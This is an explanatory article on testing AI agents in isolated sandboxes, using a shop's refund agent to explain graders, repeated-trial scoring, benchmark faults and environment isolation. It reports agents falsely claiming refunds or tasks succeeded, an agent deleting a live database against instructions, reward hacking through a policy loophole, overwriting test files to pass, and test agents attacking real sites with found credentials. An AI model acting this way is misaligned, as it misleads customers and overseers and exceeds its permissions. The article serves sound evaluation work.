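# Sandbox testing of AI agents before deployment

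## What it means to test an agent in a sandbox

Sandbox testing an AI agent means running it in an isolated copy of its working environment, before it deals with real customers, money or systems, and checking whether it produces the results its makers intended. An agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, together with the software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. A tool is any function the model can call, such as one that searches order records or instructs a payment system. The sandbox holds stand-ins for those records and systems, so a mistaken payment moves no money.

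An agent is a model together with the software around it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an Anthropic guide for engineers, treats a test of an agent as a test of both working together. If a team swaps in a newer model, or keeps the model and rewrites the tools, it has a different agent, and the old test results apply only in part.

### Why ordinary software tests fall short

Programmers usually test conventional software by giving it a fixed input and comparing the output with the one they expect. This works because the same input normally gives the same output, and because someone has specified in advance which action follows from which condition. With an agent, the model chooses each action during the task, often based on what a customer has just typed.

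In their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that a minor error early in a run can cascade into a high-impact action. In *τ-knowledge*, a set of banking tasks from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, a task takes 9.5 tool calls on average and sometimes as many as 33. An agent that got 99 percent of calls right and never recovered from a mistake would complete about 90 percent of ten-call tasks and 72 percent of 33-call tasks. This rough estimate is pessimistic because agents do notice and repair some of their errors, but it explains why checking single answers tells a developer little about whether an agent can complete a whole task.

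Agents also change the systems they work in. A reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's wrong tool call alters a record, and the agent's later steps start from that altered record. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) notes that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Testers therefore have to inspect the environment after the run as well as read the agent's messages, and they have to run the test where damage does not matter.

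An agent can also succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Language models normally draw each next word at random from a set of likely ones, and one different word can lead to a different tool call. Reducing the randomness does not solve the problem. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose the most likely next word (reasoning models, which don't offer this setting, ran at their defaults). Agents that could solve a task still often failed when they tried it again. Tiny differences in computer arithmetic and server load are enough to change what an agent does during a run.

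Newer models still give inconsistent results when a test is repeated. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) compared five runs of each of 66 command-line tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks on its first run, but failed 21 of those in at least one of the other four runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent software and model 52 times each on a single programming job. Results typically varied more between identical runs of one combination than between the averages of different combinations. A single pass is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will perform on later runs.

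### One trial of a refund agent

Suppose a shop has an agent that handles 10,000 refund requests a day. The agent can look up orders, read the refund policy, issue refunds of up to $100 on its own, and hand conversations over to staff. It must pass larger claims to a person. Mistakes with money are a reasonable concern here. When Rabanser and colleagues examined simulated customer service, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation across all the models.

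Before release, the shop writes a **task**, one test case with a starting state, an instruction and criteria for success. In the starting state, the test database contains order 5127, a $38 kettle delivered six days ago, with no refund against it. A language model plays the customer, and its instruction is to say that the kettle arrived cracked and ask for the money back. To pass, the agent must leave exactly one refund of $38 on that order, change nothing else in the database, and tell the customer the amount.

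One attempt at the task is a **trial**. The **test harness**, the software that sets up tasks and runs trials, loads the starting state and opens the conversation. The simulated customer complains about the kettle. The agent looks up the order, reads that the shop accepts returns within 30 days, and calls the refund tool. The tool returns an error reporting that the payment service did not respond and no refund exists, with an instruction to try again. Instead of trying again, the agent tells the customer that the $38 refund has gone through and should arrive within five days. The customer thanks it, and the conversation ends.

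The harness has recorded every message, tool call and tool result in a **trace** (Anthropic calls it a transcript), where the error message appears directly before the agent's assurance. The **outcome** is the state of the environment when the trial ends, and here the refunds table is empty. The **grader** is the code, model or person that scores the trial. For this task, a few lines of code are enough. They check for a $38 refund on order 5127, find none, and mark the trial as failed, whereas a grader that read only the agent's closing message would have passed it.

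Outcomes do not settle everything, however. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, an influential test of customer-service agents, score each trial as

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database matches the intended one, r_output is 1 if the agent gave the customer the necessary information, and each is otherwise 0. They point out that an agent can score 1 and still have broken the rules, for instance by issuing a return without first asking the customer to confirm it. The shop faces the same difficulty. A $38 refund to someone who never proved that the order was theirs leaves the same refunds table as a proper one, and only the trace distinguishes the two.

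The kettle trial follows a pattern that several researchers have catalogued. *HINTBench* (2026) lists it as a "state false report", in which a tool returns a failure and the agent reports a success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls it false success and looked for it in 9,876 published test conversations by eight families of models. Agents failed 895 of the 4,029 retail conversations, which are the closest to the shop's work. In 47 percent of those failures, about one in ten of all retail conversations, the closing message claimed an action that had not happened. Across all domains, the share of failures that took this form ranged from 13 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The latter is a reasoning model, and in its written reasoning it tended to conclude that the action must have worked instead of checking.

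The shop cannot infer its own rate from these figures. Its requests may be easier than the benchmark's, and the models are no longer the newest. Advani also sorted the failures by matching phrases in the last message, a method that agreed with human readers on 91.5 percent of a sample. But if the shop's agent did this at even a tenth of the retail rate, about 100 customers a day would be waiting for money the shop had not sent.

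False success made up only 3 percent of failures in Advani's telecom conversations, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of things. Advani does not claim that the checking caused the difference, because only one domain allowed it. A customer seeking a refund, in any case, cannot look into the shop's database.

Stronger models also falsely claim to have completed tasks. Sediqin and colleagues reran the graders on 97 professional tasks and confirmed such claims in 17 runs by Claude Opus 5 and 55 by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They add that a false report does not prove the agent knew it was false. A false report can also be mostly true. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done, but it had uploaded to a different branch from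 the one the request was about.

### Four parts that can be synthetic or real

Sandboxes vary in how lifelike they are. The user, the request, the stored records and the tool results can each be synthetic or real, so either label alone is too coarse for a whole test.

| Part | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|
| User | A language model plays the customer | A person types the messages |
| Request | A tester invents a complaint about a kettle | The shop takes a complaint from last month's conversations and removes the name |
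| Stored records | A program generates customers and orders | The shop copies past orders and strips out identifying details |
| Tool results | Code or a language model produces the payment service's reply | The sandbox plays back a reply recorded in actual use |

In τ-bench, the customer, requests, records and tools are all synthetic. A version of GPT-4 plays the customer. The researchers wrote the requests, and they used a language model to help write the code that generated the retail records of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The tools are working Python functions, but they read and write only these invented records.

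Some other mixtures of real and simulated parts can answer questions that an all-synthetic test cannot. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated customer with real people on 165 τ-bench tasks and kept the agent and the scoring the same, which isolates the effect of having a real user. The shop might instead have a simulated customer ask about copies of real orders. That would expose the agent to duplicate accounts and half-cancelled purchases, which a generated database may lack, but it would not show how real customers write.

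Tool results deserve the same attention. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) plants faults in some of its simulated business systems, including a write that succeeds and then times out. For the refund agent, this would reverse the kettle trial. The tool would report a failure although the refund exists, and an agent that tried again would pay the customer twice. A sandbox whose payment tool always reports its state correctly would never reveal this problem. So when a supplier says that it tested an agent "on real data", it is useful to ask which of the four parts were real.

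### The regulatory sandbox

Regulators use "sandbox" to mean something else. In *Chapter VI* of the EU AI Act, it is a scheme that a public authority sets up and controls, in which companies can develop and test a new AI system, if suitable with real users and in real settings. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes trials of limited length that follow a plan agreed with the authority. A 2026 publication of the same title from EPRS, the European Parliament's research service, mentions schemes that predate the Act in financial technology, transport, energy and health.

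A firm in a regulatory sandbox may therefore be serving real customers under supervision, and a firm can use an isolated test database without ever speaking to a regulator. The refund agent could go through either kind of sandbox, or both. The word "sandbox" without "regulatory" means the isolated technical environment.

### Where the method came from

Software teams have long tested new releases in a staging environment, a copy of the live system, before customers get them. Testing an agent also requires somebody to talk to it and something to answer its tool calls. ToolEmu, in 2023, used language models to make up the tools' replies in order to expose safety risks. A year later, τ-bench added a simulated customer who reveals the request over several messages. GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, solved about 61 percent of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving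 the same task in all eight of eight attempts was only about 25 percent.

The τ-bench benchmarks have since become harder. Barres, a researcher who works on them, dates the second version to June 2025 and the third to March 2026. In Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, success still depends on the final state of the database, however polished the conversation sounds. According to Sierra, leading models now routinely pass 80 percent of tasks in the older airline, retail and telecom domains. On the newer banking tasks, where the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents, the best result was 25.5 percent at launch and later 37.4 percent, with GPT-5.5. A high score on one set of customer-service tasks doesn't guarantee a high score on another, which is a good reason for the shop to write its own tasks.

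AI systems have also begun to build the agents. Shi and colleagues asked coding agents to build a customer-service agent using a business's records and, in some tasks, answers from a simulated client. They then tested the finished agents on simulated customers. The best coding agent, Claude Opus 5, built agents that passed 23.9 percent of the trials, compared with 82.2 percent for a reference agent written by experts. The coding agents had tested their work before handing it over, but those tests were based on the same misunderstandings of what the business wanted.

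The shop therefore starts by writing down what a correct refund is and how a grader will recognise one. It then sets up the copy of the order database and the payment tools, and chooses between synthetic and real data for each part of the test. Next, the testers look for edge cases, meaning unusual but possible situations, such as a customer who splits a $120 claim into two of $60. They also decide how many trials each task needs for its pass rate to be informative. The shop then releases the agent to a small share of customers at first, and runs the tests again after every change to the model or its tools. It can then show regulators and business clients its results, along with an account of what the tests could not establish.

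## Stating the intended outcome and grading against it

No grader can check an aim like "Handle refunds well", so the shop's testers have to replace it with conditions that are plainly true or false of the database and the trace. They need to state what must be true at the end, what must never happen along the way, which steps the agent may not skip, and when it should refuse or hand the customer over to staff.

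| Condition | For the refund agent | What the grader inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Required end state | Order 5127 has exactly one refund, of $38, and the agent has told the customer the amount | The refunds table and the agent's messages |
| States that must never occur | Refunds on an order add up to more than its price, or another customer's record changes | Every database change during the trial |
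| Limits on the path | The agent confirms that the order belongs to the customer before it pays | The order of the tool calls |
| Refusal | A customer asks for money back 45 days after delivery. The agent pays nothing and explains the 30-day limit | The refunds table and the agent's messages |
| Handover | A customer claims $140. The agent pays nothing and opens a staff ticket with the order number and the reason | The refunds and tickets tables |

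Testers can easily miss a forbidden state, because the database may look right again by the end. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) includes 50 tasks based on the workflows of a large payments company. In one of them, a customer's account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent immediately emptied the account to pay a $60 bill. A refund and a correction then came in, and the account closed at $28.66. The agent had made the payments the customer wanted and the closing balance was high enough, but the trial failed because the balance had fallen to zero. The refund agent could also pass through a forbidden state by paying the $38 twice and then reversing one payment.

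Zhao and colleagues count a trial as a success only if

Success = G and P and F

where G means that the agent reached the requested goals, P that it met the requirements on how it got there, and F that it left protected records alone and caused no forbidden side effects. A good result on one cannot make up for a failure on another. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, reached the goals in 42.0 percent of its runs but met all three conditions in only 32.7 percent. The difference was 3.4 points for GPT-6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5 scored 64.0 percent either way. On these tasks, then, checking only the goals flattered the weaker model much more than the strongest ones.

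To pass a task that it should refuse, an agent should have to do something specific as well as leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38 percent of the airline tasks in τ-bench are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes. The grader passed an agent on these tasks if the database stayed the same, so an agent that returned empty replies scored 38 percent, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. The shop's refusal task therefore also requires an explanation, and its handover task requires a ticket.

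### When to grade the trace

Researchers disagree about how closely a grader should inspect the steps an agent takes. Anthropic's guide advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) removed from its business benchmark every task whose checks depended on the sequence of tool calls.

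*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found misconduct in many trials that had passed. GPT-5 read τ-bench traces from three models and applied six checks, including whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly and reported data accurately. Between 27 and 78 percent of each model's successes failed at least one check. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68 percent to 61 when only outcomes counted. When a success also had to pass all six checks, Mistral-Large-3 scored 16 percent and Kimi-K2-Thinking 27. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged and agreed with it on about 94 percent of them. However, GPT-5 was also one of the three agents under test, and the method treats a misquoted rule as severely as a forbidden payment.

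Some rule violations hardly matter to a customer. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined traces with perfect outcome scores on the second version of τ-bench. Of the 723 violations it counted in Claude's traces, 449 were cases of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions prohibited. A shop that failed trials for this would learn little about whether its agent handles refunds correctly.

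A sensible compromise is to grade the outcome of every task and add trace checks only for rules that the shop would enforce on a human clerk even when the refund was correct. For example, the grader would check that the agent confirmed who owns the order, but not whether it read the policy before or after looking up the order. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) similarly applies each check only if the task declares it. The available checks cover actions, their arguments, their sequence, the reply, the final state and the absence of forbidden acts.

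The shop also has to decide how to grade attempts that fail harmlessly. In another task from Zhao and colleagues, the agent tried to make a payment before the customer had approved it. The payment tool blocked the attempt, the customer then approved, and the second attempt went through. No money moved without permission, but the grader still marked the trial as failed. This seems right for a refund agent, since the next version of the payment tool may not have the same safeguard.

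### Code, model and human graders

A code grader, such as the one that looked for the kettle refund, can also search the trace for an identity check before the payment. It is fast and cheap, and gives the same result every time. But it can detect only the forms of success its programmer thought of.

A model grader is a language model that reads the trace and answers a question from a written rubric, such as "Did the agent explain why it refused?" It can handle any wording, but it costs more than code and may grade the same trace differently each time. Human graders are slower and more expensive still, but testers use their judgement as the standard for checking the model grader. Anthropic recommends using code wherever it works, models where the question needs judgement, and people mainly to check the other two.

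The kettle task can use all three. Code checks for one $38 refund and a prior identity check, a model judges whether the closing message is clear and polite, and staff read a sample of the conversations. Anthropic suggests using a separate model call for each question in the rubric and telling the model to answer "Unknown" when the trace does not contain enough information. It also favours partial credit. Developers benefit from knowing that an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but never issues the refund is closer to working than one that fails at once. When deciding whether to release the agent, though, the shop should count such a trial as a failure, because the customer has not received the refund.

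### Calibrating a model grader

Before relying on a model grader, the shop should find out how often it agrees with people. Two members of staff label the same 100 conversations as acceptable or unacceptable, without seeing each other's labels or the grader's, and then settle their differences. Suppose the comparison comes out like this:

| | Staff: acceptable | Staff: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
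| Grader: pass | 86 | 6 |
| Grader: fail | 4 | 4 |

The grader agreed with the staff on 90 of 100 conversations, but it passed six of the ten bad ones. A grader that passed everything would also have reached 90 percent agreement, because 90 of the conversations were fine.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that would arise by chance if each side kept its own pass rate. Here the grader passes 92 percent and the staff 90 percent, so p_e = 0.92 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.836, and κ = (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.39. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

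Some published results also show high percent agreement but low kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a model that judged the simulated users agreed with a human annotator on 77 percent of 100 traces, but kappa was 0.142 because the annotator had passed 90 of them. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a model judge and a code check of the trace agreed 77.6 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.09.

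The shop should also measure how well people agree with one another, because it cannot expect a grader to agree with them much better than that. *ClawTrack* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.851 between its model judge and human experts, and 0.874 among the experts, which leaves little room for improvement. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) sets two requirements in advance. Its judges had to reach a kappa of at least 0.70, and people could reject no more than 15 percent of their accusations of lying. The judges had to meet both requirements on 30 items used to develop the grading prompt and on 30 others that people labelled only after the prompt was final. The shop's grader would fail both requirements, since staff rejected four of its eight fail verdicts.

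Kappa gives equal weight to wrongly failed and wrongly passed conversations, but the shop should not. If staff review every conversation that the grader fails, a false alarm takes them a few minutes, while a wrongly passed conversation may never be noticed. The shop should therefore care most about the share of bad conversations that the grader passes. One of the judges in *MM-ToolSandBox* passed only 2 of the 56 traces that people had failed. Ten bad conversations are too few to measure this share well, so the testers should add known failures to the labelled set.

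The calibration holds only for the grader that the shop tested. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software vendor's account of a talk by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic, recommends versioning the judge's model, prompt and rubric together, and recalibrating when the judge model or the mix of tasks changes. Otherwise a change in the judge may raise the score even though the agent is the same. Even a well-calibrated grader measures only what its rubric covers, and real customers also value things that automatic scores miss.

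### Scoring repeated trials with pass@k and pass^k

Because the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, testers need a way to score several trials together. Two measures with confusingly similar names are in common use. If an agent passes a given task with probability p on each independent trial, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k trials, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that passes 75 percent of the time. Its pass@3 is about 98 percent, and its pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42 percent.

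Pass@k suits work where someone can try several times and keep the best result, such as writing a program that either runs or doesn't. Pass^k is the better measure for the shop, because a customer with a cracked kettle gets only one conversation and the shop wants every such customer to get the same correct treatment.

Testers never know p exactly, so they have to estimate pass^k from recorded trials. If an agent passes c out of n trials, they can use the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only passes. This share is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. With six passes in eight trials, 20 of the 56 groups of three contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 36 percent. Cubing the observed 75 percent pass rate would give 42 percent, and this method overestimates pass^3 on average when trials are few.

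The formulas apply to one task at a time, so raising a whole suite's average to the power k gives the wrong answer. If an agent always passes one of two tasks and passes the other half the time, its average is 75 percent, but its pass^3 is (1 + 0.125) / 2, or 56 percent. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Sol passed 61.3 percent of single runs. The cube of that is 23 percent, yet the model passed 40.0 percent of the tasks in all three runs, because its successes were concentrated in certain tasks. If the shop knows which kinds of request the agent often gets wrong, it can hand those to staff and leave the rest to the agent.

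### How grading goes wrong

A score can be wrong because the task is ambiguous. In the best-known example, an airline task in the second version of τ-bench, the airline's policy forbade changes to basic economy bookings, and the grader expected the agent to refuse. But the policy did allow basic economy passengers to move to a higher cabin, and passengers in higher cabins could change flights. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, used these rules to upgrade the customer first and then change the flight. In other trials it cancelled the booking and made a new one. The grader scored these solutions as failures.

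In *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic calls the upgrade an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution, but says that in other contexts similar behaviour could count as reward hacking, where a model games its rules or objectives. The model's system card, a longer technical document, describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. The behaviour stopped when Anthropic's researchers rewrote the policy to rule out any path to a changed flight, which suggests that the wording largely caused it. The shop's rule has the same loophole if it says that no refund may exceed $100, because two refunds of $60 would satisfy it. The rule should instead limit the total refunded on one order to $100.

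Such faults can also distort comparisons between models. Anthropic fixed the loopholes and several other problems in the airline tasks. Opus 4.5 and the older Sonnet 4.5 had both scored about 70 percent on the original tasks, but on the corrected ones they scored 87.8 and 77.4 percent. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but it sent the corrections to the benchmark's authors, and it advises against using the original airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy.

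Testers can recognise an ambiguous task when many trials fail in the same way and the agent's reading of the instructions is reasonable. Sometimes the instruction and the grader contradict each other. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked agents in some tasks to reach a stated score, but its graders required them to exceed it. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

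Graders also reject correct work. On CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of published research, Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent, partly because the grader marked 96.12 as wrong when the expected answer was 96.124991…. After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and gave the agent less restrictive software, it scored 95 percent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In 10.7 percent the agent had done the task, and in another 4.7 percent the task was broken. One broken task was to report the battery level of a machine that had no battery data.

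The error rate depended heavily on the kind of grader. WebArena, which compares text, web addresses and page contents, had wrongly failed 5 of 23 runs, while WorkArena, which checks records and fields in a business database, had wrongly failed none of 24. The sample is small, but the result is encouraging for a shop whose main check reads a refunds table. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so their audit does not measure how often a benchmark passes bad work.

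Defects in the test harness can make a model seem to have improved more than it has. In the talk that Arize describes, Buleandra gave the example of a newer model that beat its predecessor by nine points on a data-analysis test. He saw in the traces that the newer model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the harness. Once he repaired the fault, much of the gain disappeared. Other defects let agents cheat. Zhu and colleagues found that in SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files with a check that always succeeds and score 100 percent without doing any of the work. They recommend looking into odd patterns in pilot runs, such as an agent that succeeds only on the hard tasks.

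Finally, a suite may include only cases where the agent should act. If every task in the shop's suite involves a valid claim, an agent that refunds everybody gets a perfect score. Anthropic met this problem with web search in Claude. It needed some questions that called for a search, such as the weather, and others that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Running two useless agents through a suite, one that always gives refunds and one that never does, is a quick way to check whether it is one-sided, since neither should score well.

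Such faults are common even in widely used benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten and found seven whose graders could mark results incorrectly, and seven with tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant skill or could not pass at all. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI auditor that checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 25.7 percent of the tasks, and in 20.6 percent of those involving agents or tools. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73 percent of a sample of its major findings, so the true share may well be lower.

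### Checking the tasks before trusting the scores

The shop can catch many of these faults with a **reference solution**, a run that passes every grader and so proves that the task is possible. Zhao and colleagues made one for each of their 50 tasks. They then checked that the graders accepted runs that reached the goal by a different valid route and rejected runs that broke one particular rule. For the kettle task, a run should pass if the payment tool fails once and the agent succeeds on a retry. A run should fail if the agent refunds the wrong order, or if it pays twice and reverses one payment. The testers can also change a fact, such as moving the delivery date back to 45 days ago, and confirm that the reference solution now fails.

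Another check is whether two experts in the business, working separately, would reach the same verdict, which is Anthropic's standard for a good task. Suppose a customer reports a cracked kettle on day 29 and posts it back on day 33. If the head of customer service would give a refund and the finance manager would not, the policy is unclear, and the shop should settle the rule before it marks an agent wrong.

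Someone also has to read the traces. Dong and colleagues suggest labelling each recorded failure as a genuine failure by the agent, a mistake by the grader, a broken task, or unclear. Tasks that no trial passes deserve attention first, since Anthropic finds that with the strongest models, a task with no success in 100 trials is usually broken. Wang and colleagues found that their auditor reported 8.5 percent more tasks with major faults when it could read recorded runs as well as the task files. The shop's testers should also read a sample of passed trials, because reading only the failures would miss cases where the grader wrongly passed the agent.

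## Building the test environment

To test its refund agent, the shop needs a copy of its systems where the agent can run. The testers first cut this sandbox off from everything real. Then they decide how each tool will respond, load a starting state, and make sure the test harness can restore that state, record every call, and deliberately cause faults.

### Isolating the network, files and credentials

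The safest approach is to start with a sandbox that can reach nothing and add connections one at a time. The refund agent needs access to its tools and to the model, which usually runs on a supplier's servers. The public internet and the shop's internal network stay blocked. Any files the agent uses are disposable copies. The graders and reference solutions are outside the sandbox so that the agent cannot overwrite them, which was possible on SWE-Lancer.

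The agent should hold only credentials that the testers made for the sandbox and that the live payment service would reject. Configuration files copied from a live system often contain working passwords, so someone has to check them for passwords before the first run. Qi and colleagues recommend giving each tool the fewest permissions it needs and limiting what each credential can do. The credential used for the order search, for example, should not allow changes to orders.

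This precaution is justified even for an agent that processes kettle refunds, because agents under test reached real systems in 2026. The *Incident Report* (2026) from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, discloses that agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test of hacking skills. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes another case, in which Irregular, a security testing company, intended to keep its test offline but left it connected through a configuration mistake. An OpenAI model then attacked a real website that it apparently took for part of the exercise.

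The models in both tests were told to hack and ran with reduced safeguards, so the results are poor evidence of how often a customer-service agent would do the same. They are more useful for showing what can go wrong with a sandbox. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but this was untrue, and the instruction did not block their access. A short program inside the shop's sandbox can try to reach an outside website and the live payment service, and the harness should start only if both attempts fail. The fictional target's name also matched a real web address, so invented customers should have email addresses with an ending reserved for examples, such as ".example", which can never belong to anyone.

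In both incidents, an OpenAI model used credentials that it had found and no tester had issued to it. The shop should assume that its agent may use any working password it can reach. The shop also needs an alarm for unexpected network traffic and a rule about who stops the test. AISI's evaluation started on 25 July, and its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Containment then took about an hour.

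OpenAI has since changed its own research systems, partly in response to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that stay active when nobody is using them. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI also redrew its network boundaries so that a breach of one workload cannot by itself give access to the internet or internal networks. A shop can apply the same ideas cheaply by giving the sandbox its own database server and credentials that expire after each run.

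### Live, read-only and mocked tools

A mocked tool looks the same to the agent as the live one, but a stand-in handles its calls. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) mocked all 281 tools in its tests because live tools limit how many requests they accept, may change real customer data, and often have no isolated test version. The researchers took the tools from a working catalogue and kept the interface through which an agent finds and calls them. The shop should also keep its live interface, so that it tests the agent it will release.

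Some tools can stay real. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), a project that trains agents, combines real engines for running code with mocked business tools. A program that only calculates something can do little harm inside an isolated sandbox. For the refund agent, a reasonable division would be:

| Tool | In the sandbox | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search orders | Working copy of the database | A refund must show up when the agent looks at the order again |
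| Read the refund policy | Live, read-only | Reading a rule changes nothing, and the agent sees the wording that staff use |
| Issue a refund | Mocked payment service that writes to the test database | No money may move |
| Hand over to staff | Mocked ticket system | Staff should not receive invented complaints |

The credential has to enforce read-only access, because an instruction doesn't prevent the agent from writing data. Even read-only access to customer records would send real personal details to the model, which is one reason to copy the order database instead of connecting to it.

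### Loading, resetting and recording

The starting state for the kettle task should include order 5127, a few similar orders and other customers, so that an agent could refund the wrong order. It should also set a fixed current date. If the database gives 3 March as the delivery date but the sandbox uses the real date, then by mid-April the agent will correctly refuse the refund under the 30-day rule, and the grader will mark it wrong.

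After each trial, the harness discards the environment and reloads the saved starting state. If the $38 refund from the first trial remained, the second agent would find that the customer had already received the money. The trials would also not be independent, and pass@k and pass^k require independent trials. A full reset covers the database, files, unsent messages and any notes the agent keeps between conversations. Trials that run at the same time each need their own copy of the environment. To check the reset, testers can run the reference solution, restore the starting state and compare every table with the original.

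The harness should record each call's arguments, reply, start and end times, and resulting database changes, including any that a later call reverses. The log belongs outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot edit it. Qi and colleagues favour logs that reveal any tampering and leave out personal data where necessary.

### Injecting errors and delays

In a sandbox where every tool works, an agent never has to recover from a fault. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OCCUBENCH*, measured how faults affect agents in simulated workplaces, where a language model stands in for the systems the agent uses. They tested nine models with two faults per task, each affecting two consecutive tool calls. Agents could eventually get normal results by retrying.

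The agents completed an average of 67.5 percent of tasks without faults, 62.6 percent with obvious errors such as time-outs, and 53.4 percent with silent faults, such as missing fields or a list cut off after one or two entries. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 71.5 percent without faults, 68.1 percent with obvious errors, and 53.9 percent with silent faults. Newer models may cope better. The gap between obvious and silent faults makes sense because a time-out is a clear signal to try again, whereas the agent has to notice for itself that a list is incomplete.

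The shop's testers could make the order search omit the kettle order and return only the customer's other order. A careful agent would search again, or ask for the order number, before telling the customer that no such order exists. The testers could also make the refund tool take 20 seconds to respond, to see whether the agent issues a second refund instead of waiting.

Hu and colleagues produced faults by adding instructions to the prompt of the model that simulated the workplace. Faults are more repeatable if the harness intercepts a chosen call, such as the first refund request, and returns the error itself. Each task with a fault should have an otherwise identical version without one, so that testers can see how much the fault mattered. The grader may also need to check for a different end state. For example, if the payment service never recovers, the correct result is no refund, an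 honest message and a ticket for staff.

### Four ways to answer a tool call

The four main methods of supplying a mocked tool's replies differ in the resources they require and in how they fail.

| Method | Cost | Fidelity | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed replies | Minutes of writing per reply | Right only for calls the testers foresaw | The agent pays a refund, looks again, and the order still shows none |
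| Working copy of the system | Engineering work at the start and whenever the live system changes | High for the rules it includes | The copy lacks one of the live system's rules or error codes |
| Emulation by a language model | Little to set up, then a model call for every tool call | Plausible replies to almost anything, but unreliable records | A fake write: the tool reports a refund that it never recorded |
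| Recorded replies | Low once logs exist, apart from removing personal data | Exact for the call on record | The new agent makes a call that nobody recorded |

Fixed replies suit tests of a single step, such as whether the agent retries after a payment error. They fail in longer tasks because the right reply depends on what the agent has already done.

A working copy of a tool keeps its own records, so later replies reflect earlier actions, but the programmer may misunderstand the original. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tested copies of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, against 50 recorded interactions with the real tools, half of them failures. For each interaction, the researchers reconstructed the state just before the call, loaded it into the copy, and compared the copy's reply with the real one. Without the reconstruction, a difference might only have meant that the two systems held different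 data. The copies' replies scored about three times as high on text similarity as those of a baseline simulator, which gave generic error messages instead of the server's specific codes. An agent needs those codes to decide whether to retry a payment or ask for another card.

The main argument for emulation is that it saves engineering work. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* that building a separate environment for every job takes too much effort. Their simulator needs only descriptions of the tools, the policy, the reply format and an example. When an agent asked for customer details that the simulator did not have, the simulator made up an email address, a street address and a date of birth. Training on invented interactions like this raised an open 32-billion-parameter model's score from 36.9 to 58.9 percent on the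 airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench.

Inconsistencies in the environment matter more in testing than in training, because a grader needs a definite right answer. If the emulator invents a date of birth and the simulated customer gives a different one, an agent that checks identities will turn away a genuine customer.

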